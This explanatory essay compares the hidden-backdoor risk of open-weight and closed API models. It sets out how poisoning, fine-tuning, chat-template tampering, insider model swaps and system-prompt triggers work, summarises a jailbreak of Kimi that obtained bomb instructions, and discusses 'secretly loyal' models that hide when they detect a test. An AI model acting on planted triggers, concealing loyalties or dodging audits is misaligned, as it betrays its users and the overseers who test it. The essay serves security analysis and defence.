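# Do Open-Weight AI Models Carry a Greater Risk of Hidden Backdoors than Closed API Models?

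## What a hidden backdoor is and how models reach their users

A hidden backdoor in an AI model is a behaviour that someone deliberately planted and that stays dormant until a chosen condition, called the trigger, appears. The trigger can be a word, a topic, a date or a situation. Until it appears, the model answers questions and passes tests like any other.

Many organisations now choose between downloading an open-weight model, whose trained contents anyone may copy and run, and paying for access to a closed model, which stays on its provider's servers. According to Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese*, the strongest open-weight models since 2025 have come from Chinese laboratories. Washington debated in 2026 whether to ban or restrict them, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. People who download a model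 can examine the finished file but did not see the training. Customers of a closed model see neither, and rely on a provider that controls everything from the training data to the server. It is not obvious which group runs the greater risk.

### Weights, training and triggers

In a post on detecting backdoors, Microsoft divides a language model into weights, which are "large tables of numbers", and the code that turns those numbers into text. The largest models have more than a trillion weights, and training sets them in stages. During pretraining, the developer runs a very large amount of text through the model and adjusts the weights so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). Many developers add a further stage on chosen material such as code, mathematics or very long documents. The resulting model can continue a text but is a poor assistant, so the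 developer fine-tunes it on examples of requests and good answers, including refusals of dangerous requests. The developer then applies reinforcement learning, which scores the model's attempts and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring ones more likely.

These stages all alter the same numbers, and an attacker can plant a backdoor at any stage. The planted behaviour is stored in the same numbers as the model's grammar and general knowledge, so an inspector cannot find and read it as a line of code. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues point out in *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026), a review of openness and security, that no clear link connects those numbers to what the model will do.

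A harmless example of a backdoor is a model that normally writes in English but switches to German after an odd phrase. Someone can plant it by slipping documents into the training data in which English text continues in German after that phrase. The model learns both the normal behavior and the exception, so users who never type the phrase never see German. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted a language switch of this kind in a 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia, an open research model (parameters are roughly the same as weights). They measured how often the trigger produced the switch, how often the model stayed in English without the trigger, and how often it stayed in English when given a similar but different phrase. Someone planting a backdoor wants all three scores near 100%. The third score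 affects concealment, because people are more likely to stumble on a backdoor that also responds to similar phrases.

Some planted behaviours don't need a fixed phrase to trigger them. A model with a secret loyalty, an undisclosed disposition to advance some actor's interests, judges for itself when to act on it.

### What does not count as a backdoor

A backdoor, unlike a bug, is deliberate, but the two can look alike from outside. Microsoft notes that a benign failure in the pipeline can also produce a model that seems normal in most cases but behaves differently under specific conditions. An investigator who finds such behavior still has to show that someone planted it and identify who did. Zingg and colleagues add that even a proven backdoor in the training data would not show that the developer was responsible, since the developer may have collected text that a third party had already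 tampered with.

A bias that anyone can see by asking is not a hidden backdoor, because no secret condition switches it on. For example, when the Japanese internet company Rakuten released its Rakuten AI 3.0 model in March 2026, some Japanese users objected to its answers on the disputed Senkaku islands (Diaoyu in Chinese), which set out China's claim as well as Japan's, according to World Journal's *日最強「國產大模型」被扒全是中國代碼*.

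In a jailbreak, the person using the model persuades it to ignore its safeguards. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that the security company Mindgard did this to Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Mindgard persuaded the model that it was running inside a safe test environment, and it then produced bomb-making instructions. Mindgard needed no help from anyone who had trained the model, whereas a planter installs a backdoor in advance. A backdoor can have the same effect as a jailbreak, because the planter can choose dropping the safeguards as the behaviour that the trigger releases.

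Malware in a model file is ordinary malicious code, hidden in the file or its accompanying data, that runs on the user's computer when the model loads. Conventional security tools scan for this code. A backdoor in the weights does not run code by itself, so a file can pass a malware scan and still contain a backdoor.

### Two channels and the cases between them

In the download channel, a developer publishes the weights, usually on a model hub such as Hugging Face, and users run them on hardware they choose. These users have white-box access, which means they can examine the weights and the model's internal activity. In the API channel, the provider keeps the weights, and customers send requests to its servers through an app or an API (an interface that lets one program send requests to another). These customers have black-box access, which means they can see only inputs and outputs. Claude,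 GPT and Gemini reach their users this way.

Much use doesn't fit either description cleanly. Cloud companies run open-weight models on their own servers and sell access to them, so many users of "open" models never download anything. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer that released its V3 model in December 2024, publishes weights and also runs its own API. Customers of these services could in principle download and inspect the public weights, but they have to trust that the host is running those weights and not an altered set.

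Other products put a new name on someone else's weights. Rakuten presented its 3.0 as Japan's largest high-performance model, and a government programme paid part of the training cost. Users who opened the configuration files found that the underlying model was DeepSeek V3. In its press release, Rakuten (2026) credited "the best from the open source community" without naming DeepSeek, and World Journal reports that the download included a file with DeepSeek's copyright notice only after users had complained. DeepSeek's licence allows such reuse, but a buyer worried about backdoors who thought the model was Japanese would have asked questions about the wrong company. A compressed copy, *RakutenAI-3.0-NVFP4*, now circulates too, and anyone who downloads it relies on DeepSeek, Rakuten and whoever compressed it.

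Companies also build closed products on open-weight models. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company, which sells a coding tool, started with Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, trained it further on a large body of mostly code, and then applied reinforcement learning on programming tasks. Cursor chose Kimi using evaluations of how well it predicted Cursor's own code, what it knew about coding and how well it kept track of a program's state. A backdoored model could pass all of those. The Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times reports in *Harvey's Kimi K3 move signals growing traction among US businesses* that Harvey, an American legal AI company, has built its first in-house model on Moonshot's Kimi K3. Customers of products like these are in the same position as other closed-model customers, except that the underlying model came from an open-weight developer.

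Open weights do not imply open data or open training code. DeepSeek published the weights of its V4 models in 2026 under a permissive licence, but the accompanying paper names no specific datasets, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*. Zingg and colleagues place Meta's Llama 4, Alibaba's Qwen 3, Google's Gemma 4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 in the same category, with public weights but closed data and training pipelines, though a few developers publish all three. Someone who downloads one of these models therefore has little information from the developer about how it was made.

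### Who could plant one

Zingg and colleagues describe who could put a backdoor into a model. An outsider can post doctored text on websites, forums or code repositories (data poisoning), but won't know whether or when a developer will collect it. A redistributor can alter published weights and offer the copy on a page that looks like the original's. An insider at the developer has privileged access to the data, code or weights, but must get past the organisation's reviews and audits. The developer itself only has to get past outside scrutiny. The review's example is a developer whose AI agent covertly sends users' data back to it.

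| Who plants it | People who download the weights | Customers of a closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider who poisons public data | Exposed | Exposed |
| Insider at the developer | Exposed | Exposed |
| The developer itself | Exposed, through a file that stays fixed once downloaded | Exposed, through a model that the provider can change at any time |
| Redistributor | Exposed, unless they check the copy against the original | Exposed only if the provider built on an altered copy |

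Downloading a model adds another party who could plant a backdoor, the redistributor. A user can catch a swapped file by comparing its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the contents, with the one the developer published. Not all users know to do this, as Zingg and colleagues note, and a matching hash does not rule out a backdoor in the original file. In the mixed cases, users are exposed to risks from more than one company. A Cursor customer depends on the staff and data of both Moonshot and Cursor. People who use a model through a host also depend on that host, which could change the weights before serving them.

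### How little poisoned text it takes

The outsider is a concern for both channels because developers of open and closed models alike train on public text. Anthropic acknowledges that its closed Claude models learn from text across the internet, including personal websites and blog posts, and DeepSeek trained its open-weight V4 partly on filtered web data. Earlier research on poisoning had usually assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which is a great deal of text for a large model. In October 2025, Souly and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed that in their setting this share had little effect on whether poisoning worked.

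The researchers trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to be an efficient use of computing power, so the training text ranged from about 12 billion tokens for the smallest model to 260 billion for the largest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through this text. To separate the effect of model size from that of data size, they also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text. They repeated each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

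The backdoor was designed to make the model produce gibberish, a harmless behaviour, when the trigger appeared in its input. Each poisoned document consisted of up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets) and 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. The team chose gibberish because it can be measured straight after pretraining, whereas many of the more dangerous behaviours can be measured only after fine-tuning. They tested the models on 300 clean passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the output, a measure of how unpredictable each successive token is. When the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the text was visibly degraded.

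The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but 100 were not enough. With 250, perplexity rose by more than 200 by the end of training. Those documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data. If an attacker had needed to control 0.1% of the data, as previously assumed, the attack would have taken roughly 155,000 documents of the same length.

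The number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their share in the team's language-switching test on Pythia. The same was true in fine-tuning, where the planted behaviour was compliance with harmful requests. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model. The team got the same result with OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through the public API, so keeping the weights private does not stop a poisoned fine-tuning set from working.

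Souly and colleagues did not show that 250 web pages can corrupt a commercial assistant. They did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later stages that turn a raw model into a product. Anthropic's earlier Sleeper Agents experiments examined persistence, but in backdoors that were not planted during pretraining. When Souly's team kept training the poisoned Pythia models on clean text, the language switch slowly weakened, at a rate that varied with how they had mixed in the poison. Anthropic also cautions that behaviours such as writing insecure code are harder to plant than gibberish, and that the trend may not continue in larger models. DeepSeek V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens, more than a hundred times the largest amount in the study.

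An attacker must also get the poisoned documents into the training data. Anthropic argues that this was always the main obstacle, more than the number of documents required, since anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one poisoned page could simply make it longer. Getting them in may be easier than it sounds, as Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by Nicholas Carlini and others that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. The findings of Souly and colleagues do mean that neither open-weight nor closed developers can count on the sheer volume of clean data to dilute the poison.

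### A way to compare the channels

Counting the people who could plant a backdoor does not settle which channel is riskier, because planting is only the start of the harm. The risk can be split into four factors:

*risk = chance that someone plants a backdoor × chance that checks miss it × chance that the trigger occurs where it can do harm × harm done before someone stops it*

Each factor is conditional on the ones before it. The second is the chance that checks miss a backdoor, given that there is one, and the third applies only to backdoors that the checks missed. These will tend to have rarer triggers, because testing will probably catch a crude backdoor that responds to a common word. Multiplying average figures for each factor could therefore give a badly wrong answer. The risk also has to be calculated separately for each kind of person who might plant a backdoor and then added up,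 since a developer is better placed than a stranger on a web forum both to hide a backdoor and to trigger it.

The third factor depends heavily on the model's task. In Anthropic's example for the gibberish backdoor, an attacker puts the trigger phrase on a website, and any affected model that retrieves the page becomes useless. An agent that browses the web may well encounter that phrase, but a model that only summarises a firm's own invoices probably never will, whichever channel the model came through.

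A channel can raise one factor while lowering another. Using invented figures, suppose the chance of a backdoor is 1 in 1,000 for a closed model and 2 in 1,000 for a downloaded one because of redistributors, and that examining the weights cuts the chance of missing it from 80% to 40%. The chance of an undetected backdoor is then 0.8 in 1,000 for both models, so the comparison depends on the last two factors. A downloader who never examines the weights faces a chance of 1.6 in 1,000.

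## The case that open-weight release raises the risk

The case against open-weight models rests on how many people can alter a model before it reaches its user, and on where the best open-weight models come from. Two former US State Department advisers make this case at length: Ryan Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks*, and Daniel Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

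Those who believe open-weight release raises the risk argue that people who download a model can't know what went into it, because they don't get the record of its training. Strangers may also have altered the file after the developer released it. The model then often runs as an agent, a program that takes actions such as editing files or sending messages, with access to the user's documents. And many of the leading open-weight developers are subject to China's National Intelligence Law, which obliges companies to help the state's intelligence services.

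Only the last step of the argument is about China. Fedasiuk himself presents the difficulty of auditing models as a problem with AI as a technology, so it would remain even if no open-weight models came from China.

### A product without its training record

A company that receives a suspicious program can, as a last resort, reverse engineer it to work out what it does from the compiled file alone. Nobody can yet do the same with a model's weights. *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026), an essay from Semgrep, a company that sells code-security tools, starts from this limitation.

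Semgrep compares the situation to an example from a 1984 lecture by the computer scientist Ken Thompson. In his example, a compiler, the program that turns source code into runnable software, secretly added a backdoor to everything it compiled, including later versions of itself. Reviewers could read all the source code and find nothing, because the malicious code was only in the compiler they had inherited. Thompson concluded that people who inspect a system must also trust everything used to build it.

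Fedasiuk concludes that an organisation that builds on someone else's base model without independently verifying it inherits any flaws or deliberate backdoors it contains. He reports that more than 15% of corporate AI projects rely on models from public repositories. He also cites the 250-document result of Souly and colleagues, and warns that security teams would struggle to find a backdoor without knowing what to look for.

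All of this is true of closed models too, whose customers have no training record either. But those customers have a contract with a provider that holds the record and could search it if something looked wrong, whereas the permissive licences common among open-weight models, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, disclaim all warranties. This difference matters once someone suspects a backdoor, but it does little to change the chance that there is one.

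*Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, a reply by the blogger flyingpenguin, argues that the problem is integrity, meaning whether a file is what its maker says it is, and that reverse engineering is the wrong test. The remedies would be a documented lineage that others can check, training that others can repeat, and protection that makes tampering with the file visible. But outsiders can repeat the training only if the developer publishes the data and code, and most open-weight developers don't. For a typical official release, users may be able to confirm that nobody has altered the file since it left the developer, but they can't learn much about what happened before.

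### From the official release to the user's computer

A model can change several times after its developer uploads it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists the weights, add-on files, text-processing files and loading code among the things an attacker could tamper with at this stage. The table shows the usual steps, though few models go through all of them.

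| Step | What can change | What record remains |
|---|---|---|
| Official upload | Weights, settings, loading code and the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens), at the hands of anyone with upload rights | File hashes and a dated history of changes on the hub, but rarely the training data |
| Fine-tune: further training by someone else | Potentially every weight | The base model's name and whatever the author wrote on the model card, the page that describes a model |
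| Merge: combining the weights of several models, for example by averaging them | Potentially every weight, and any parent could be the source of a backdoor | The parents' names, if the author lists them |
| Adapter: a small file of extra weights that works on top of a base model | The behaviour of the combination | The base file still matches its official hash, but the adapter comes only with its author's description |
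| Compressed copy: the same weights at lower precision | Nearly every stored number | Usually the original's name, with no signature or build record in the most common format |
| Prompt template: a script that arranges each conversation before the model reads it | The instructions that reach the model, while the weights stay the same | Readable text that users can compare with the official version |
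| Download | The whole file, if the page is a look-alike or a mirror holds a different copy | The developer's hash, if the user looks it up and compares |

Changes like these are routine. Hugging Face (2026) reports that its site holds more than two million public models. Companies' share of model development there fell from around 70% before 2022 to roughly 37% in 2025, while unaffiliated developers' share of downloads rose from 17% to 39%. Many of those developers compress, adapt and republish other people's base models.

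Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year, more than any other country's. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Alibaba's models, most of which carry the name Qwen, had passed 3 billion downloads in six months, against 418 million for Google's and 227 million for Meta's so far in 2026. Alibaba says others have made more than 300,000 derivative models from its own. Constellation Research quotes a lower count from Hugging Face of 151,448 Qwen derivatives, compared with 82,506 for Google. Users added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026. The third-largest source of derivatives was Unsloth, an account that publishes compressed copies of models and versions prepared for fine-tuning.

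The download totals only roughly indicate how much models are used, since servers that fetch the same file repeatedly can inflate them. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, by Longpre and colleagues, counts 2.2 billion downloads across 851,000 models over the five years to August 2025. That is fewer than Fortune reports for Alibaba alone in half a year. Growth may explain part of the gap, but the two figures probably measure different things.

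The 151,448 derivatives are not equally risky. According to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, about 200 models, or 0.01% of those on Hugging Face, account for nearly half of all downloads. Most derivatives have hardly any users. Checking the 200 most popular models would therefore cover much of what people run, although an attacker targeting one company needs only one download.

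Compressed copies are the least secure part of the open-weight supply chain. Developers typically publish weights at full precision, which many users can't run. A model with 30 billion weights takes up about 60 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, which requires a server, but only about 15 at 4 bits, which a good laptop can handle. So volunteers and small companies make the compressed versions. The most common format for them is GGUF, a single file that contains the weights and everything else needed to run the model. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in April 2026 there were more than 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 Hugging Face repositories, and that these files circulate without signatures, build records or any record of who has handled them. Users tend to mistake a high download count for a sign of safety.

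Fogel and colleagues also showed that an attacker can put a backdoor in the prompt template without changing the weights. Across 18 models, average accuracy fell from 90% to 15% when the trigger appeared and didn't measurably change otherwise. Hugging Face's automated scans, which look for malware and unsafe file formats, raised no warning. Strictly speaking, this backdoor is in a template packaged with the model rather than in the model itself, but a user would notice no difference.

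Pillar Security, the security company where Fogel and Cohen work, reported the template problem to Hugging Face in July 2025, and the platform declined to classify it as a security issue. Fedasiuk emphasises this refusal and takes it to mean that Hugging Face regards verifying the models it distributes as somebody else's job. That seems fair as evidence about platforms, but it is weaker evidence that things are easy to hide in open-weight models, because a template is about the easiest part of a model to check. It is readable text, and Fogel and colleagues have released a tool that compares it line by line with the developer's official version. The tool produces some false alarms, since many organisations customise their templates for good reasons.

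### The price of an altered copy

Training a large model costs millions, but planting a backdoor in one is cheap. In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for Semgrep, added a backdoor to an existing open-weight model in about an hour for under $100. Digital Trends reports that ten poisoned training examples were enough to make the model reliably write code with a flaw that lets attackers run commands on someone else's machine. Larger models were easier to corrupt than smaller ones.

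Ten examples is far fewer than the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed, but the two attacks aren't directly comparable. The 250 documents had to take effect among billions of tokens of ordinary text during pretraining. Paxton-Fear started from a finished model and chose all the additional training herself, as any redistributor can.

The experiment shows that cost is no reason to think altered copies are rare, but it doesn't show that anyone would download one. An attacker still has to attract users to a new page, imitate a trusted account, or break into one, and any of these may be harder than the training. However, an attacker could produce many altered models in an afternoon and release them under different names, so the attack could succeed even if most of them were ignored.

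A customer can also fine-tune a closed model on poisoned examples, as with GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the resulting version is private and normally stays inside that customer's account. The two channels differ in that someone who poisons an open-weight model can give the weights to strangers under the original's name, while the customer of a closed model can't.

### Suspicious files and hidden behaviour

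Fedasiuk cites a count by the security company Protect AI as evidence that the danger is real. By April 2025, the company had identified over 352,000 suspicious files across 51,700 models on Hugging Face.

The figure of 51,700 models is real, but it mostly measures malware risk rather than backdoors in how models behave. Protect AI's scanner examines the format of model files, and scanners of this type look chiefly for files that could run unwanted code when a computer opens them. The scanner may therefore flag a model that behaves normally once it is running and miss one that has a backdoor.

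Even as a measure of malware, the figure depends heavily on what counts as "suspicious". Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a study in which another security company, JFrog, found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models on the same site, or fewer than one in 2,500.

Semgrep, which wants the industry to worry more about this risk, wrote in July 2026 that there was no public evidence that anyone had deliberately poisoned a widely used open model. Such a case would be direct evidence, but because detection is poor, the lack of known cases is only modest reassurance. Still, the demonstrations by Paxton-Fear and by Fogel and colleagues, like the scanning figures, mostly concern what third parties can do to a model or have uploaded to a hub, so they provide almost no evidence about the official releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek or Moonshot.

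### What hashes and signatures can establish

Comparing a file's hash with the developer's is an easy and strong defence against altered copies. With SHA-256, a widely used hashing method, changing a single weight gives a completely different hash, and nobody has published a practical way to construct a second file with the original's hash.

If the developer's hash appears only on the hub page that also offers the file, an intruder who can replace the file can also replace the hash. A digital signature solves this problem, provided users get the developer's public key from a source they trust. The developer signs the hash with a secret key kept somewhere other than the hub, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An intruder who lacks the secret key can't produce a valid signature for an altered file.

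Hubs are an obvious target because so many users depend on them. After an intrusion into its systems in July 2026, Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (small applications that run on the site), and that its own software packages were clean. In a later technical report, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company stated more definitely that the incident affected no customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages, apart from five datasets that the intruder accessed. These are the company's own findings, but users could also check for changes themselves where developers had signed their files.

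Both methods work only for exact copies. Fine-tunes, merges and compressed copies differ from the original on purpose, so a mismatch with the official hash is not evidence of tampering. Someone else can still check a compressed copy by repeating the conversion from the official weights, with the same software and settings, and comparing the files. Natanzi and Tang list such reproducible builds among the safeguards for this stage, along with signed files, model cards and inventories of components. Developers could also publish signed compressed copies, which would remove the main reason to use a stranger's.

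Fine-tuned models are harder to verify. To repeat the training, a checker would need the author's data and exact settings, and large training runs rarely give identical numbers twice. In practice, users must rely on the author's word or on signed statements that record which file the author started from and how they changed it. A signed statement can still be false, though the signature would show users who was responsible.

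A matching hash or a valid signature doesn't rule out a backdoor in the original model. These tools therefore protect well against tampering by redistributors but don't reduce the risk that comes from the developer.

### When the model can act

A backdoored agent can do more harm than a backdoored chatbot because it acts with whatever permissions its user has granted. Natanzi and Tang observe that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. In one of two demonstrations by Fogel and colleagues, a web-browsing agent with an altered template quietly passed on a user's full payment details. In the other, a group of software-writing agents put poisoned code into the software it produced for downstream users, so the damage would spread to people who had never run the model.

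Agents therefore raise the last two factors in the risk calculation, but they do so whether the model is open or closed. Closed models power many of the most widely used agents, with the same access to files and accounts. If anything, people who run a model on their own machines can limit the risk more than API customers can, because they can disconnect it from the internet. A disconnected agent can't send documents to anyone, but it could still write code with a deliberate flaw, which would take effect wherever that code ran.

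Remler makes a similar point against the idea that running a Chinese model locally makes it safe. He accepts that local hosting stops data from flowing to China and rules out manipulation through the API. But he argues that code written by a start-up may later belong to a defence contractor, so users can't reliably separate sensitive work from the rest. He adds that some traits, such as political slant and vulnerability to malicious instructions, come with the weights. A hidden backdoor in the weights would too, though neither of his examples is one.

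### Developers under Chinese law

The 2017 National Intelligence Law requires Chinese organisations to "support, assist, and cooperate" with state intelligence work. Remler adds that Chinese rules on algorithms and generative AI, issued in 2022 and 2023, give the authorities access to training data and model parameters, and that rules from 2021 require companies to report security vulnerabilities to the government before disclosing them publicly. The intelligence services can therefore learn of a weakness while foreign users are still exposed to it. According to Remler, no Chinese company has the legal grounds or political freedom to refuse the party's requests.

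Remler assesses seven leading Chinese developers, from giants such as Alibaba to a research laboratory owned by a hedge fund. The law applies to all of them, so the differences between their business plans would matter little if the state made a demand. Chinese models' share of the world's AI workloads has also grown, from 1% in late 2024 to 30% by the end of 2025, according to Fedasiuk.

This is an argument about what the Chinese state could do. Remler cites as precedent the backdoors that US and allied regulators have reported in Huawei equipment. There is less public evidence for AI models. CNAS (2026) counts five reports on Chinese open-weight models since January 2025 from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and says they found serious security vulnerabilities and deep alignment with the Communist Party's ideology. Weak safeguards can do harm, but they are not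 evidence of a secret trigger. However, a government that knows about an accidental weakness may not need a planted one, and victims might never learn which it had used.

The larger difficulty is that the same law covers a Chinese developer's API. Remler concedes this and stresses that API customers have no technical means to verify that the model answering them is the one advertised, or that nobody has altered its output on the way back. A provider that controls the whole system could easily produce malicious outputs. Each request also sends the provider information, and Fedasiuk notes that a single call to DeepSeek's V3 could carry up to 100,000 words of a customer's code and earlier conversation to servers in China.

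Suppose the Chinese state wants to sabotage one foreign company. If the company uses the API, the developer can identify it by its account, alter the model for that customer alone and change it back the next day. If the company has downloaded the weights, the developer must have planted the behaviour before release, with a trigger that identifies a target it may not yet have known about. Every copy would then contain the same backdoor, any researcher might find it, and the developer could not recall the copies. Someone who has already chosen a Chinese model and fears that Beijing will pressure its developer therefore has good reason to download the model rather than use the API.

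Most buyers, though, are choosing between a Chinese model they can download and an American one they can't, because the strongest models currently divide that way. Choosing the Chinese model changes both who developed the model and how it is released, and Fedasiuk and Remler are right that the Chinese government has unusual powers over the company that trained it. The extra risk comes from the developer. Google and Meta also publish weights, so a buyer can avoid Chinese jurisdiction and still download a model, though a somewhat less capable one.

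Redistribution is the part of this case that applies specifically to open weights. Anyone who reposts a model's weights can plant a backdoor in them for less than $100, and a closed model has no equivalent risk unless its provider built on an altered copy. A company that downloads the official weights and checks the developer's signature takes on almost no extra risk, but someone who picks a compressed copy because it has a lot of downloads is trusting a person they may know only by username.

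## The case that closed models leave more room for a hidden backdoor

The company that trains a closed model also stores it, runs it and writes the hidden instructions it receives. The model doesn't pass through redistributors, but customers have to trust that company at every step. People who consider closed models the greater risk think these customers are worse off than people who download open-weight models, because outsiders couldn't tell if the company, or someone inside it, abused that trust.

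On 24 July 2026, the industry letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argued to American policymakers that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect" and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. The 25 original signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face. By early August there were 235, according to the software developer Simon Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Google and OpenAI joined after the launch although they offer mostly closed models, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported, but Anthropic did not join.

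The letter is weak evidence about backdoors, which it doesn't mention. Its purpose was to prevent restrictions on open models, and several signatories publish such models or sell the chips that run them. It also acknowledges that altered versions of released weights are hard to trace. According to CBS News, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied days later that open weights seemed at least as likely to hinder the development of safeguards as to help it. Open models can also be single points of failure, because downloads are so concentrated that a backdoor in one popular official release would spread widely.

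Researchers who study tampering make a more detailed argument. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes how someone could corrupt a leading model and how its developer could prevent it. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, discusses similar questions. Both are about protecting the most capable models and don't compare the safety of open weights and closed APIs, but much of the tampering they describe would be easier to do on a provider's own servers than in a published file.

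### Control after training

Any developer's staff could plant a backdoor during training, whether or not the company later publishes the weights. Banerjee and Aarne consider foreign states the most likely attackers and insiders moderately likely, but they single out executives for scrutiny. Executives can often override security controls, explain unusual access as a business need and influence the internal review that should catch them. Junior engineers have less authority, but they handle the data and weights directly and attract less attention.

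A closed provider can replace its model at any time, whereas a developer that publishes weights has released a fixed file. Banerjee and Aarne worry about an attacker who trains a poisoned version separately and then swaps it for the legitimate one. Forethought thinks this would probably be the easiest way to deploy a secretly loyal model at a company that doesn't reliably prevent such swaps. The attacker wouldn't need to get anything past the filters on training data. The altered version would also never have gone through the company's audit, so customers could read an honest and thorough audit report about a model they are no longer using.

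The provider also controls the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message, which customers often can't see. Banerjee and Aarne point out that a malicious system prompt could contain the trigger for a backdoor. With a downloadable model, one of an attacker's main difficulties is getting the trigger into the victim's input, perhaps through a web page or a document. Someone who controls the system prompt can deliver the trigger to any customer at a chosen moment and remove it an hour later. In the risk calculation, this raises the chance that the trigger occurs where it can do harm.

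An attacker inside the provider could target one customer without a backdoor in the main model, by sending that customer's requests to a different model or adding a sentence to their system prompt. Researchers who tested the service from their own accounts would find nothing wrong, and even a perfect inspection of the main model's weights would not reveal the attack.

An open-weight model can also target particular victims, but only by using details in its input. Banerjee and Aarne illustrate this with a fictional attack in 2028, in which Chinese operatives poison a coding agent so that it writes exploitable bugs only in American software. The agent identifies its targets from details such as the naming styles that federal contractors use. A downloaded model could contain the same backdoor, but the details that trigger it would be fixed at release.

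The published file also stays available. A researcher with better tools in 2028 can examine weights from 2026, whereas a provider that retires a closed model may leave outsiders with only old transcripts. This protects users only if someone examines the file and they are using that file rather than a host's altered version.

### From visible bias to secret loyalty

Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which makes a model perform worse, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. They divide subversion into three types.

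| Type | When it shows | Who chooses the harmful action | How hard it is to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic bias | Whenever the subject comes up | The attacker, as a general slant | Fairly easy, by asking many questions on sensitive subjects |
| Basic backdoor | When the trigger appears | The attacker, in advance | Hard, because tests may never include the trigger |
| Secret loyalty | When the model judges that it can help its principal, the person or organisation it serves | The model, case by case | Hardest, because the model may also judge when to hide |

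An attacker may use the same methods to plant a backdoor as to plant a secret loyalty. According to Banerjee and Aarne, the main difference is how capable the model is. Poisoned data that gives a weak model a crude bias might give a stronger one a goal that it pursues strategically. They judged that current models lacked the awareness and independence to pursue a goal this way but might acquire them soon.

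*How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats*, a LessWrong post, uses a detection method called Neural Cleanse to explain why a secret loyalty is harder to find. Neural Cleanse works on classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed set of labels. For each label, it calculates the smallest change to the inputs that would make the classifier choose that label. If one label needs an unusually small change, a trigger is probably acting as a shortcut to it. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger beforehand.

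A secretly loyal model may have no fixed input or output for a defender to search for. It might slant a policy summary in one conversation, insert a security flaw in another, and behave normally in a third because it detects signs of a test.

However, a loyalty has to be to someone, and few people are in a position to plant one. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, a post by an IAPS author, estimates that there are about 25 high-priority principals, mainly senior officials and the heads of AI companies. Including every technical insider at the leading laboratories would add another 500 to 2,000 of lower priority. Testers can invent situations in which each principal stands to gain and check whether the model favours them. Nobody could write a similar list of all possible trigger phrases. But each loyalty test takes more work than trying a phrase, because the tester has to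 distinguish loyalty from ordinary variation across many conversations.

The LessWrong post also argues that a general loyalty probably takes more poisoned data than a simple trigger, which would give filters more chances to catch it. One commenter strongly disagreed, arguing that a large model has already learned what the Chinese Communist Party is, what it wants and how a covert supporter would behave, so training would only have to activate a role the model can already play. The post's author agreed that the model would have this knowledge but still thought a lasting disposition would be harder to instil, and left open how much harder.

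Researchers have already built models with simple secret loyalties. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) found that auditors who saw only outputs rarely detected these loyalties, though knowing the principal, the party the model secretly served, helped. Four months earlier, Forethought had guessed that black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty, but it may have had broader loyalties in mind. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, notes that people can already train such loyalties into open-weight models. The danger therefore exists in both open-weight and closed models, but customers of a closed model always see only its outputs, as those auditors did.

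### Grok's hidden instructions

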